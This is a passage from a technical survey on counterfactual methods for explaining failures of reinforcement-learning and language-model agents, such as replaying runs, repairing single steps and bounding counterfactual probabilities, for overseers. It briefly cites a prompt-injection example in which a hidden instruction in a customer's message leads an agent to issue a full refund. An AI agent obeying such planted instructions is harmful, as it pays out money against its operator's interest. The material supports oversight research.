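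Let h(s, r, c) be the highest average reward obtainable in the last r steps, starting from state s with at most c changes left. With aₜ for the action the agent actually took at that point (t = T − r), the recursion is

h(s, r, c) = max { R(s, aₜ) + Σ P_τ(s′ | s, aₜ) h(s′, r − 1, c),
max over a ≠ aₜ of [R(s, a) + Σ P_τ(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)] }

The sums run over all next states s′. The first line covers keeping the agent's action, and the second covers using one change to switch to the best alternative. When no changes are left, only the first line applies, and h is zero when no steps are left.

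For the pump with k = 1, the calculation starts on the last day and works backward (in thousands of liters):

- Day 3, where the agent ran slow. Without a change, a sound pump delivers 2 and a worn one 1. A change to fast would raise the sound pump's figure to 3 and is useless for a worn one.
- Day 2, where the agent ran fast. If the pump is worn and one change is left, keeping fast gives 0 + 1 = 1 and switching to slow gives 1 + 1 = 2, so h(worn, 2, 1) = 2. With no change left, a worn pump gives 1. A sound pump gives 3 on day 2 and then 2 or 1 with equal chances, which makes 4.5.
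- Day 1, where the agent ran fast. Keeping fast gives 3, and with the same noise the pump certainly wears out, so the total is 3 + 2 = 5. Switching to slow gives 2, then 4.5 with a probability of 40 percent or 1 with a probability of 60 percent, a total of 4.4.

The best single change is to slow down on day 2, once the pump is worn, which delivers exactly the 5,000 liters the farm needed. Fresh reruns would have made slowing down on day 1 look best instead, because the pump would again have its ordinary 70 percent chance of being sound. Slow running on day 1 then averages 2 + 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.45 thousand liters.

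With k = 2, the best plan does start with slow running on day 1, for an average of 5.2. The second change depends on how the imagined run develops. If the pump is worn on day 2, the agent slows down, and if the pump is still sound on day 3, the agent speeds up. The method therefore returns a policy, from which one can draw alternative runs. The best explanation with two changes also need not contain the best explanation with one.

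The number of operations grows in proportion to n²mTk, where n is the number of states, m the number of possible actions, T the number of steps and k the maximum number of changes. With 5 states, 11 possible actions, 20 steps and up to 3 changes, that is on the order of 16,500 operations, although there are more than a million ways to change up to three of the 20 actions taken.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to 73 patients treated for mild to moderate depression in a clinical trial. Each patient had 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The state was symptom severity on a five-level scale, the action was the theme of the session, and the weekly reward ran from 1 for severe depression to 5 for none. With up to three session themes changed, most patients would have done only slightly better, but for a fifth of all patients the total reward would have risen by more than 3 percent. A patient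 with moderate symptoms for 20 weeks has a total of 60, so a 3 percent gain equals just under two weeks at one level milder.

One patient stood out with an average gain of 9.5 percent. The suggested changes clustered around three sessions, the first when the patient began to get worse after an earlier recovery. The changes replaced sessions on questioning automatic thoughts with sessions on planning activities. One of the psychologists behind the original trial thought this made sense, because patients with severe symptoms struggle to work on their thoughts.

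Tsirtsis and colleagues take the small gains as a sign that most therapists chose their themes almost optimally. The gains would also be small if the theme made little difference, or if the data were too sparse to show which themes help. The data contain fewer than 1,400 transitions from 73 patients to cover 55 combinations of severity and theme, and the method treats the estimated probabilities as exact. It also never recommends a theme at a level of severity where no therapist in the data had tried it.

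*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) describes a further difficulty with long runs: the inferred noise may matter less as the imagined run moves away from the real one. If none of the states that could come next in the imagined run could have come next in the real one, the real run carries no information about their random numbers, and Gumbel-max falls back on the ordinary transition probabilities. From there on, the supposed counterfactual is just a fresh rerun. Kazemi and colleagues remove actions that lead into such situations. A strict rule may leave hardly any alternatives, which is no help when the patient was heading for an irreversible decline. They therefore also allow a looser rule, which requires the real run to influence the imagined one at least once within a given number of steps.

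### States that are measurements

Sorting blood pressure into a few levels loses detail. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) instead uses models with continuous states, in which exactly one noise value fits each observed transition. The next state is a prediction plus the noise times a scale, and both the prediction and the scale depend on the current state and action. For example, if the model predicted a blood pressure of 70 with a scale of 4 and the actual reading was 62, the noise was −2. With the same noise, another drug with a prediction of 80 and a scale of 5 would have given a reading of 80 − 2 × 5 = 70. Because this leaves no uncertainty in the counterfactual run, the search only needs to find a sequence of actions, not a policy.

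The search becomes harder because each sequence of actions leads to its own exact readings, so there is no short list of states to tabulate. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case quickly. They use A*, an algorithm that first extends the partial sequence with the highest sum of the reward so far and an upper limit on the reward still obtainable. The limit relies on the assumption that patients in similar states, with the same treatment and noise, will stay similar. A* always finds the best sequence, though in the worst case it has to try them all. In one typical setting, with 12 steps and three changes, the effort was equivalent to checking about 7,400 of more than 3 million sequences.

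Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested the method on the hospital records of 15,992 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, doctors chose among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The outcome was a standard score of organ failure, summed over the stay. Changing three of these choices would have improved the median patient's score by only 5 percent. For 176 patients, about 1 percent, the improvement was at least 15 percent, and they suggest that experts look at those cases. In one such case, the changes found by the method were more fluids early on and a partial switch to vasopressors later, which would have improved the score by 19.9 percent.

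All this assumes that nothing outside the model influenced both the treatment and the result. If doctors gave a strong drug to patients who looked worse in ways the records omit, the model will wrongly attribute their decline to the drug. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 sepsis patients, hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes from the model, and let a reinforcement-learning agent learn a treatment policy from the remaining data. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the doctors', although it was worse. The counterfactual runs overrated it just as much, and in 10 percent of all cases they showed a patient who had died surviving under the new policy. But a reviewer could check these cases individually against the patients' charts. In one, the agent would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

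### Different models, different explanations

Even with a complete set of variables, data on transitions do not determine the causal model, and different models can give different explanations of the same failure.

Suppose 100 pumps are in sound condition on the morning of day 1, and 50 of them would wear out at fast speed and 30 at slow speed. Experiments can establish both numbers, but not how many pumps are in both groups, because no pump can go through the same day at both speeds.

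| Pumps that would wear out at both speeds | Chance that slow running would have saved a pump that wore out at fast speed | Average liters after slowing down on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 of 50, or 40% | 4,400 |
| 15 | 35 of 50, or 70% | 5,450 |
| 0 | 50 of 50, or 100% | 6,500 |

Slowing down on day 2 delivers 5,000 liters in every case. It is the best single change in the first row, which is what Gumbel-max assumes, but slowing down on day 1 is better in the other two. An overseer would therefore hear either that the agent should have reacted to the worn pump or that it should never have started so fast, depending on an assumption that no amount of transition data can test. Knowing how the machine works might help. If heat in the bearings causes all the wear, a pump that fails on a slow day would also fail on a fast one. If fast running overheats the pump and slow running lets silt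 settle in it, the pumps that fail on slow days may hardly overlap with those that fail on fast days.

*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) treats each such arrangement as a *coupling*, a joint distribution of the two results that leaves each one's probabilities unchanged. Gumbel-max is one of many couplings. Oberst and Sontag knew of no other model that is stable and can represent any set of probabilities, but later researchers found some. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), which applies the method to text, defends Gumbel-max on other grounds. Gumbel-max is the only model that fits if one assumes that outcomes compete by score in the way a classic theory of human choice describes. It is unclear why that theory should apply to a pump, which does not choose whether to wear out.

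### Bounds instead of a single number

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the range of answers that all compatible models allow. Let p be the probability of the transition that actually happened, and q the ordinary probability of the result in question under a different action or in a different state. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability lies between

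max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, q / p).

For the pump, p is 0.5 and q is 0.7, which gives the table's range of 40 to 100 percent. If the actual transition was certain (p = 1), the range shrinks to the single value q. The range tends to widen as p falls. So the more a failure was due to bad luck, the less an overseer can learn from the data about what would have happened otherwise, and these are the failures where the overseer most needs to separate luck from error.

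Finding the range by brute force is practical only for the smallest problems, because a causal model has to assign a probability to every possible way of mapping states and actions to next states. The pump has 16 such mappings, but the therapy data, with five levels and 11 themes, has 5⁵⁵, a number with 39 digits. Lally and colleagues prove that the search always reduces to short formulas like the one above. In their tests, using these formulas was 4 to 251 times faster than sampling the noise for Gumbel-max.

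The range of possible values for a counterfactual probability can be too wide to be useful. In one toy example, a system moves from state 0 to state 1, but it had a probability of 0.3 of staying in state 0 and 0.3 of moving to state 2. From state 1, it ordinarily moves to state 0 with a probability of 0.4 and to state 2 with a probability of 0.6. Without assumptions, the probability that it would have moved to state 2 if it had started in state 1 can be anything from 0 to 1, while Gumbel-max gives 0.65.

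Lally and colleagues find the rise from 0.6 to 0.65 unreasonable. States 0 and 2 were equally likely in the real run and neither occurred, so the run gives no reason to favor state 2. The increase comes from the scoring. From state 1, state 0 is the less likely result and needs a lucky random number to occur. But a very lucky number would have made state 0 occur in the real run too. Since it didn't, the model excludes the luckiest numbers.

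To avoid such results, they add an assumption called *counterfactual monotonicity*, which has two parts:

- The result that actually occurred cannot be less likely in the counterfactual case than it ordinarily is there.
- A result that could have occurred but didn't cannot be more likely than it ordinarily is.

In the toy example, the second part caps the probability of state 0 at 0.4 and that of state 2 at 0.6. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so they equal these caps. For the pump, the first part keeps the risk of wear at slow speed at 30 percent or more, which narrows the chance of a sound pump from 40–100 percent to 40–70 percent. Lally and colleagues also assume stability, but only for the transition that occurred, which doesn't narrow the range further. If stability had to hold for every transition that might have occurred, the chance of a sound pump would be exactly 40 percent.

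The assumptions usually narrow the ranges less than the toy example suggests. In a fairly predictable grid world, where an agent has to reach a goal without entering a dangerous square, the average width of the ranges fell from 0.100 to 0.082. In a less predictable version, it fell from 0.646 to 0.552, so the average range still covered more than half of the scale. Lally and colleagues see this as evidence that the assumptions exclude few models, but it also means that most of the uncertainty remains. The assumptions are optional, and someone who suspects that silt and heat wear out different pumps should drop monotonicity.

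The ranges can be used to search for the policy with the best worst case. Across 100 runs of the less predictable grid world, the average worst-case reward was −81 for such policies and −230 for policies based on Gumbel-max. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the figures were 1,660 and −85. The size of these differences shows how much can depend on the choice of model, although some difference was expected because only the first kind of policy aims for a good worst case.

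### The smallest change that works under every model

The ranges above assume the transition probabilities are known. In a follow-up paper, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti drop this assumption. They use recorded runs to estimate an interval for each transition probability, chosen so that, with say 90 percent confidence, all the intervals contain the true values. They then compute the counterfactual range across every set of probabilities within the intervals and every causal model that fits each set.

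A *minimal robust counterfactual intervention* is a policy that raises the expected reward to a chosen threshold even in the worst case, with the fewest changes to the agent's actions. The search uses the same kind of recursion as h(s, r, c), but at each step, after the policy has picked the action with the best prospects, it assumes the least favorable probabilities in the range. The search starts with no changes allowed and raises the limit until the worst case reaches the threshold. For the pump and a threshold of 5,000 liters, the minimal intervention is one change, on day 2. Slowing down on day 1 might average more, but could also average only 4,400 liters.

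The guarantee is conservative, so the method may require more changes than necessary. The worst case may combine probabilities that no single causal model would produce together, and some of the lower limits are looser than they need to be. The threshold also applies to the average outcome. If the chance of a sound pump were 70 percent, slowing down on day 1 would reach 5,450 liters on average but still leave the farm short in 30 percent of cases.

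Lally and colleagues tested the method in simulated environments, mostly with intervals learned from 100,000 runs. It recommended about as many changes as were required when the true transition probabilities were known. Gumbel-max often recommended too few, particularly in the predictable grid world and in an aircraft task. An overseer who relied on Gumbel-max would have believed that a smaller correction was enough, although under some equally plausible models it was not.

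In one grid-world run, the agent walked into a fire. Changing only its second move turns it back toward the start. Most of the counterfactual runs then avoid the fire, but none reach the goal. With two changes, the policy corrects the move that led into the fire, and more than 60 percent of the runs reach the goal. The smallest set of changes that explains why the agent burned therefore differs from the smallest set that explains why it didn't reach the goal, and the second set is not the first with one more change added.

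The tests also show how much of the uncertainty is statistical and how much is causal. In the predictable grid world, the true average reward of one policy was 333. Estimates based on 10,000 runs placed it between 183 and 398, and estimates based on a million runs placed it between 241 and 389. With perfectly known probabilities, the range was still 249 to 387, so most of the uncertainty left after a million runs was causal, and more data would not reduce it. Even 10,000 runs are far more than the therapy trial could provide, so both kinds of uncertainty will be large in many real problems.

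### What to conclude from a wide range

The overseer can sometimes reach a conclusion even when the range is wide. If a correction passes the failure test even at the unfavorable end, as slowing the pump on day 2 does, it would have worked whichever model is right. If it fails even at the favorable end, it would not have worked. The overseer must leave open whether the change would have prevented this failure only when the threshold lies inside the range, as it does for slowing the pump on day 1. Choosing Gumbel-max to get a definite answer in that case would hide the fact that the answer depends on the choice of model.

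More runs help if the width comes from wide intervals for the transition probabilities. If it comes from doubt about the causal model, the overseer needs to know more about the mechanism or the particular case. For example, a temperature log from day 1 could show that the bearings had overheated, which would spare the overseer from inferring much of the noise.

How much this doubt matters depends on what the overseer wants to do. Before holding the agent's first decision responsible for the dry field, the overseer needs to know whether a slow first day would have saved this pump, and the evidence doesn't settle that. The probabilities are enough for deciding how the agent should run its next pump, because a slow first day lowers the risk of wear from 50 to 30 percent regardless of what would have happened to the pump that failed.

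## Replaying and repairing runs of language-model agents

The reinforcement-learning agents above choose from a fixed list of actions or set an amount, but a language-model agent acts by writing text. The text may be a line of reasoning, a message to another agent, or a *tool call*, a structured command such as "refund €16" that other software carries out. A search cannot try every possible replacement for such an action, so in practice another language model proposes a few. There is also no natural way to measure the distance between two texts. "Refund €16" and "pay back sixteen euros" share no words but have the same effect, while "refund €16" and "refund €8" differ only in the number but give the customer different amounts.

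The agent's behavior is also random, because language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so one successful continuation is weak evidence that a correction works. The agent rereads the record of the run before each action, so it reacts to any changes to it. Most methods restore the run to a chosen step, make one change and let the agent continue. This is called a *replay*. A *repair* is a replacement for one step after which the continued run succeeds.

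Another test needs less computation because it changes one step and keeps everything after it as recorded. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions through a series of searches, warns against treating the two tests as interchangeable. For example, if the refund run's calculation of €16 were frozen, the correction at step 3 would look useless. In that study, the frozen test and a language model reading the record found the faulty search in only 25 to 48 percent of cases when it was the second or third in the series.

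### The earliest decisive mistake

The usual definition of the step to look for comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), who published Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Like Xia and colleagues, they count as *decisive* the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success:

t* = min { t : Ω(τ) = 0 and Ω(τ[t ← a′]) = 1 }

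Here the failure test Ω equals 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and τ[t ← a′] is the run that results from replacing the mistake at step t with the correct action a′.

Whether correcting a step leads to success can depend on who continues the run. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions adapt to the correction and are correct. Xia and colleagues let the same agents continue under their own policies. After the correction at step 5 of the refund run, the real agent might still send a second €8, but a flawless successor would not. If the successor is flawless, a change to almost any early step would lead to success, even if nothing was wrong with that step. Zhang and colleagues' definition therefore works only if somebody has already decided which steps were mistakes. For Who&When, three experts decided this by reading the logs, without rerunning anything.

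Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of these cases and found the label doubtful in 14. In nine of the 14, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own error. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labeled step. Five involved poor coordination. For example, a planning agent told a browsing agent to click a button that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem, so it is hard to say which of the two made the decisive mistake.

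### Correcting one step at a time

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, replace the reading of logs with a systematic search for repairs:

1. For each step before the last, a language model receives the preceding steps, the step itself, a description of the failure and the correct answer to the task. It proposes K = 3 small corrections.
2. CausalFlow inserts each correction and recomputes the later steps.
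3. The step's *Causal Responsibility Score* is 1 if at least one of the three new runs passes the failure test, and 0 otherwise.
4. If several corrections of a step succeed, CausalFlow keeps the smallest edit.

Requiring one success in three replays is a weak test of a correction when the agent's behavior varies randomly between replays. If a run would recover without a correction in one replay out of five, at least one of three replays succeeds 49 percent of the time, even when the correction is useless.

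The size of an edit depends on how many tokens stay in the same position:

Minimality = (m / L) × (1 − d / 2L)

L is the number of tokens in the longer of the two versions, m is the number of positions where both have the same token, and d is the difference in length. A higher score means a smaller edit. For example, if each word is a token and step 3 of the refund run reads "open refund policy 2025", the repair "open refund policy 2026" keeps three of the four words and has the same length, so it scores 3/4 × 1 = 0.75.

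The score compares only the wording of steps and ignores what the actions do. If the repair is "open the refund policy 2026", the extra "the" shifts every word after "open", and the score drops to about 0.2. Longer steps also score higher for the same kind of change. Replacing "16" with "8" in "refund 16 euros to the customer" keeps five of the six words and scores 0.83. Refunding the right sum would therefore count as a smaller change under this formula than opening the right file.

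Bonagiri and colleagues found that the choice of measure affects which repair counts as smallest much more in medical web research than in math problems. They compared measures on steps with at least two successful corrections. Matching by position and counting edits gave the same smallest repair for 96 percent of these steps in math problems, but for only 58 percent in medical web research. Matching by position and a measure based on similarity of meaning agreed for 90 percent and 52 percent, respectively.

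CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 percent:

| Benchmark | Task | Failed runs | Repaired | How the new outcome was determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school math | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | prediction by a language model |
| MBPP | short Python programs | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | running the program |
| SealQA Hard | web research | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | prediction by a language model |
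| MedBrowseComp | medical web research | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | prediction by a language model |

Only the 201 code repairs were checked by running the code. For the other 354, a language model judged whether the altered run would have ended in the right answer. (One passage of the appendix also lists the math problems as executed, but three others contradict it.) Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two web benchmarks and confirmed 91 and 86 percent of those they could decide. The code figures are also flawed, because the 523 passes and 488 failures add up to 1,011 runs on a benchmark of 974 problems.

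Another problem is that the model that writes the corrections sees the correct answer. The prompt forbids using it directly, but a correction that hints at it may bias the model that predicts the outcome toward success, even if the agent would not have used the hint. When the correct answer was withheld, the share of successful corrections fell by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard and by 6 on MedBrowseComp. On the code benchmark, where a program either passes its tests or doesn't, the share rose by 6 points.

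The math result also looks less impressive because the repairs only offset a drop in score caused by CausalFlow's logging format. CausalFlow needs the agent to record its work as separate, labeled steps, and in this format the agent solved 989 of 1,319 problems. The same model solved 1,162 when it could write freely, and adding the 173 repairs to the 989 gives exactly that number.

On code, Self-Refine repaired failures at about twice CausalFlow's rate. In this simpler method, a model criticizes its finished program and rewrites it, here up to three times. It fixed 384 of its 478 failures, or 80 percent, but its edits were larger, with an average minimality of 0.68 against CausalFlow's 0.82. Self-Refine is the better choice when the only goal is a working program, but one changed condition shows more about where the program went wrong than a rewritten function does. In most of CausalFlow's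 repaired runs, only one or two steps had a score of 1.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar search to produce training data. An analyzer model is given the correct answer and proposes a correction for each step in order, and the system simulates the rest of the run after each correction. The search stops at the first correction that makes the run succeed and labels the corrected step as the decisive error. AgenTracer also corrupts one step of a successful run and keeps the result if the run then fails. The two procedures produced more than 2,000 labeled runs for training a small model that identifies the faulty step from the record alone.

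Stopping at the first success fits the definition of the earliest decisive mistake, but *When Failures Propagate* points out that it may favor early steps. If every correction had a 10 percent chance of being followed by success through luck alone, the search would stop within the first ten steps 65 percent of the time, even if the decisive mistake came at step 40.

### Testing a diagnosis

Correcting every step takes a lot of computation when each replay involves several agents browsing the web. DoVer replays a run only from steps that a language model flags as possible errors. It is designed for teams in which an *orchestrator* agent makes a plan and instructs the others. The language model divides the record of the failed run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan, and flags one step in each attempt. It then writes a correction to either the orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions.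 DoVer restores the state saved just before the original message, inserts the corrected version and lets the team continue. It does this three times for each correction.

These replays solved the task 17.6 percent of the time on two sets of harder research tasks, 27.5 percent on easier research tasks, and 49.0 percent on math problems. Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that give the agents feedback only after the final answer, and neither rescued any of 26 failures from one of the harder sets. Their main results include no replays with the original message, so we can't tell from them how many runs would have recovered without the correction.

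DoVer counts a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three replays succeed, and as refuted if the team follows the new instruction at least twice but makes little or no progress. In one refuted case, the model had blamed the browsing agent for not finding a file that the agent had already opened, and telling it to open the file again changed nothing. A failed correction is not conclusive evidence against the diagnosis, though, because the model may have found the right step and written a poor correction for it.

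Between 58 and 67 percent of the diagnoses on the harder tasks remained inconclusive, often because the agents could not do what the new instruction required. One correction told the browsing agent to jump to the end of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one page. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three previously inconclusive cases. No change to a single message would have shown that the agent needed a new tool.

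They also found that several different corrections could each rescue the same run, so a different search might have produced a different explanation.

DoVer replays a run to confirm or reject a diagnosis. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the replay to improve the diagnosis. It names a suspect step, replays the run with a patch written for that error and checks whether the run now succeeds. If it does, the method compares the failed and successful runs to decide on the error's final location. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model, with the largest gains on records of structured tool use.

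### Drawing the same decision again

A correction from a model that knows the right answer shows that the agent could have done better at that step. It doesn't show how likely the agent was to do better by itself. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats a run as a structural causal model in which each action is a random draw from the agent's policy, and defines five interventions. Applied to the refund run, they are:

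- Draw the action at step 3 again from the agent's own policy.
- Force a particular action, such as opening the 2026 policy.
- Replace what a tool returned, for example by showing the agent the new rate when it opens the old file.
- Edit the history, for example by deleting a misleading sentence from the ticket.
- Let a different model take over from a certain step.

The agent continues from each intervention many times, which gives a failure rate with a confidence interval. Shah uses the first intervention, *resampling*, to search for the responsible step, because it adds no outside knowledge.

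Resampling makes harmless early steps look like causes of the failure. Suppose that at step 3 the refund agent opens the old policy half of the time, and that it always pays €16 after reading it. Resampling step 3 lowers the failure rate from the recorded run's 100 percent to 50 percent. Resampling step 1, where the agent only opened the ticket, or step 2 has the same effect, because the agent then reaches step 3 again and makes a new choice there. Resampling step 4 or any later step leaves the rate at 100 percent.

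Shah therefore selects the *latest* step at which resampling still has an effect distinguishable from zero, which is step 3 here, and calls it the point of commitment. Taking the earliest such step, as one does with deliberate corrections, would place the failure at the opening of the ticket. In Shah's own example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The rule selects the step at which the agent decided to refund, although the refund was issued one step later. Testing whether the hidden instruction caused the refund would require editing the message.

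The point of commitment can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent has a 5 percent chance at step 5 of noticing that €16 looks too high and checking the memo. With 20 reruns, this small effect would probably be indistinguishable from zero, and the rule would select step 3. With several hundred reruns, the rule would select step 5, although the agent's chance of success had already dropped sharply at step 3.

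*Before the Fall* describes a related test that compares the failure rate after each part of the recorded run with the failure rate from the start. If the refund agent fails half the time from the start but always fails after reading the old policy, the shortest stretch that makes failure more likely ends with step 3. If it always fails from the start, no stretch makes failure more likely, and the problem is a lack of ability rather than a mistake during the run. The test suite for this method has 120 tasks, including refunds and emails.

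### When two steps fail together

Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose an agent pays the wrong amount only if it miscalculates and also skips a later check. On a fresh draw, each mistake has a probability of 30 percent, and the recorded run contains both. The chance of failure depends on which steps we keep as recorded and which we draw again:

| Kept as recorded | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
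| Neither step | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Only the miscalculation | 0.30 |
| Only the skipped check | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The two mistakes together raise the chance of failure by 0.91. If we keep the skipped check and redraw only the calculation, the chance falls from 1.00 to 0.30, so the miscalculation has an effect of 0.70. The skipped check has an effect of 0.70 by the same reasoning, and the two effects add up to 1.40, more than the total. If we instead redraw the other step when measuring each effect, each is 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21, and they add up to 0.42, less than the total.

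The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages a step's effect over all possible orders of adding the steps. The miscalculation adds 0.21 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, so its share is (0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455. The skipped check gets the same share, and the two shares total 0.91.

Runs with many steps have too many combinations to try, so Shah estimates the shares from random orders. In a test on an artificial model with two joint causes and an irrelevant third step, the estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. Before rounding, they added up to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91. In another artificial model, the point-of-commitment rule found the one step that mattered.

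These tests show that the calculations work when the causal structure is known. Shah did not validate the method on real agent failures, and the demonstrations use mock tools without side effects. Real runs pose a particular problem for the Shapley calculation because it keeps some later actions as recorded while changing earlier ones, so the refund agent would sometimes calculate €8 and then pay €16.

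Resampling also misses errors that arise after the agent has written a correct command. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines failures in which software between the model and the tool altered the call. Causal Agent Replay looks for the step that determined the outcome. Because a change within a call is not a step, it would look for the fault among the agent's decisions, even though the agent had written the correct command.

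### A repair for which agent?

The best repair depends on which agent continues the run. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, give an example from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. In one failed run by a 7-billion-parameter model, the best repair was the action "go to the fridge", at step 0 if the same model continued the run and at step 20 if a related 14-billion-parameter model did. The larger model succeeded from step 0 without a repair, so a repair there did not help it.

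This matters when developers test repairs with a stronger model than the one they will deploy. Liao and Liang collected possible repairs for 60 failures of the smaller model and used five trial runs per candidate to choose one repair for each failure. When they chose repairs using the larger model's trials, the smaller model's success rate rose by 25 percentage points less than when they used its own trials. This difference was 36 percent of the advantage of careful selection over picking a repair at random.

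They also tried acceptance rules modeled on three of the methods above, this time using the failed agent's own replays. The rule based on DoVer accepts a repair if two of three replays succeed, the one based on CausalFlow accepts a repair if a single replay succeeds, and the one based on AgenTracer accepts the earliest repair that succeeds once. The repairs they chose were worth 23 to 58 points less than those chosen by full comparison, because the rules don't rank the repairs they accept. The test covered only the acceptance rules, not the complete methods, and used only failures for which some repair was known to help.

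### Changing the request instead of a step

An overseer may also want to know whether the instruction caused the failure. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies an agent that configures a mobile-phone network. An operator writes a request, the agent turns it into settings, the network returns measurements, and the agent writes a report. The operator then asks what the report would have contained if the request had been different, for example with eight users instead of five.

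To estimate what would have happened with a new request, Farzaneh and colleagues keep the noise of the original run, as in Pearl's three steps. The agent draws each token by the Gumbel-max rule, so the system can store the random numbers and reuse them with the new request. The wireless network's noise, such as signal fading, is hidden, so a neural network infers it from the settings and measurements. A simplified simulator then computes how the wireless network would have responded to the new settings.

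Farzaneh and colleagues tested this on an emulated 5G network, using 300 pairs of original and altered requests. They found the true counterfactual by rerunning the emulator with the same random seed. In 100 test cases, GPT-4 compared three candidate reports with the true one. It judged the closest to be the report based on the original run's noise in 92 cases, the one from a fresh run on the emulated network in eight, and the one from a fresh run on the simulator in none.

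Because the inferred noise is uncertain, the method can also return a set of reports. It generates candidates one at a time, keeps those that are good enough and not too similar to the ones already kept, and stops once the best is good enough. *Conformal calibration* sets the thresholds for these decisions using cases whose true answer is known. Suppose the operator accepts that the set contains no adequate report in 10 percent of cases. At that rate, one would expect 15 misses in 150 calibration cases. If certain thresholds produce only 5, their true miss rate is very probably below 10 percent, because a 10 percent rate would produce 5 or fewer misses only 0.2 percent of the time. After a correction for the number of thresholds tried, the operator can rely on the 10 percent limit with a chosen level of confidence.

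The limit applies to the average over cases like those used for calibration, and "adequate" means accepted by the judge, here a language model. Calibration also requires true counterfactual reports. An emulator can produce them by reusing its random seed, but a real network's past conditions cannot be reproduced exactly.

Reusing each token's random number has its own drawback, because the same token can mean different things in different contexts. Suppose the refund agent must answer "A" to open the 2025 policy or "B" to open the 2026 policy. It picks the 2025 policy 60 percent of the time, regardless of the labels, and this time it answered "A". If the labels had been swapped, the probability of "A" would have been 40 percent. With the same random numbers, Gumbel-max gives a probability of 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds, that the agent would still have answered "A" and so opened the 2026 policy,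 which is the correct file. Swapping the labels appears to be a promising fix, but only because the method ties the random numbers to the letters rather than to the policies they stand for.

An *abstract counterfactual* applies the luck to the meaning of the action, here the choice of policy. The labels don't affect how likely the agent is to choose each policy, so with the same luck, swapping the labels would not have stopped it from opening the 2025 policy. The drawback is that someone must decide which texts count as the same action. "Opens the 2025 policy" is an obvious category when there are two files, but a page of reasoning or an email to a customer is harder to categorize, and categorizing it differently can change the answer.

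## How far a replay can be trusted

A successful replay is evidence that the changed step mattered, but only if the agent would have failed again without the change and the replay started from the situation the agent was actually in. However, agents often succeed on a second try without any change, and a restored simulator can differ from the original in ways that ordinary checks miss.

### Recovery without a repair

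Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks. One agent solved 34.4 percent of the tasks in an average single run. In five unaided tries, it solved 52.9 percent of them at least once and only 15.5 percent every time. Results also varied at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most likely token, because rounding and the way the server groups requests still introduce small differences.

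Luck can make a run fail as well as recover. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated each of 54 successful runs of agent teams on web tasks three times at temperature zero. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed.

Canale and Soulis correct for such luck with a *paired placebo*. They replay the run k times from step t with the proposed action a′, and k times from the same step with the agent's original action aₜ. The agent then continues freely in both cases. The estimated effect of the repair is the difference between the two success rates:

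ρ̂(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Yⱼ is 1 if replay j succeeds and 0 if it fails. If a repair succeeds in four of five replays and the original action succeeds in one of five, the repair's effect is 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points. Subtracting the original action's success rate removes the agent's own chance of recovering from that point and any effect of the restart itself.

Without a placebo, we can calculate how often a useless replacement will look like a repair. Suppose an unchanged replay succeeds with probability p, and the replacements do nothing to change this. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and m independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance that at least one "repair" appears is therefore

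1 − (1 − p)^m.

Canale and Soulis's benchmark gives two values of p for the same 62 failures. Agents recovered in 27.7 percent of replays from randomly chosen steps, but in only 3.5 percent from the step before the first irreversible action. The second figure is low partly because Canale and Soulis had discarded every failure with a recovery rate above 20 percent at that step. If at least one success in three tries counts as a repair, as it does in Bonagiri and colleagues' method, CausalFlow, the chance of a false repair is 1 − 0.723³ = 62 percent for the higher value and 1 − 0.965³ = 10 percent for the lower one.

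The problem grows with the number of steps tested. The table assumes three replacements per step and the same p at every step.

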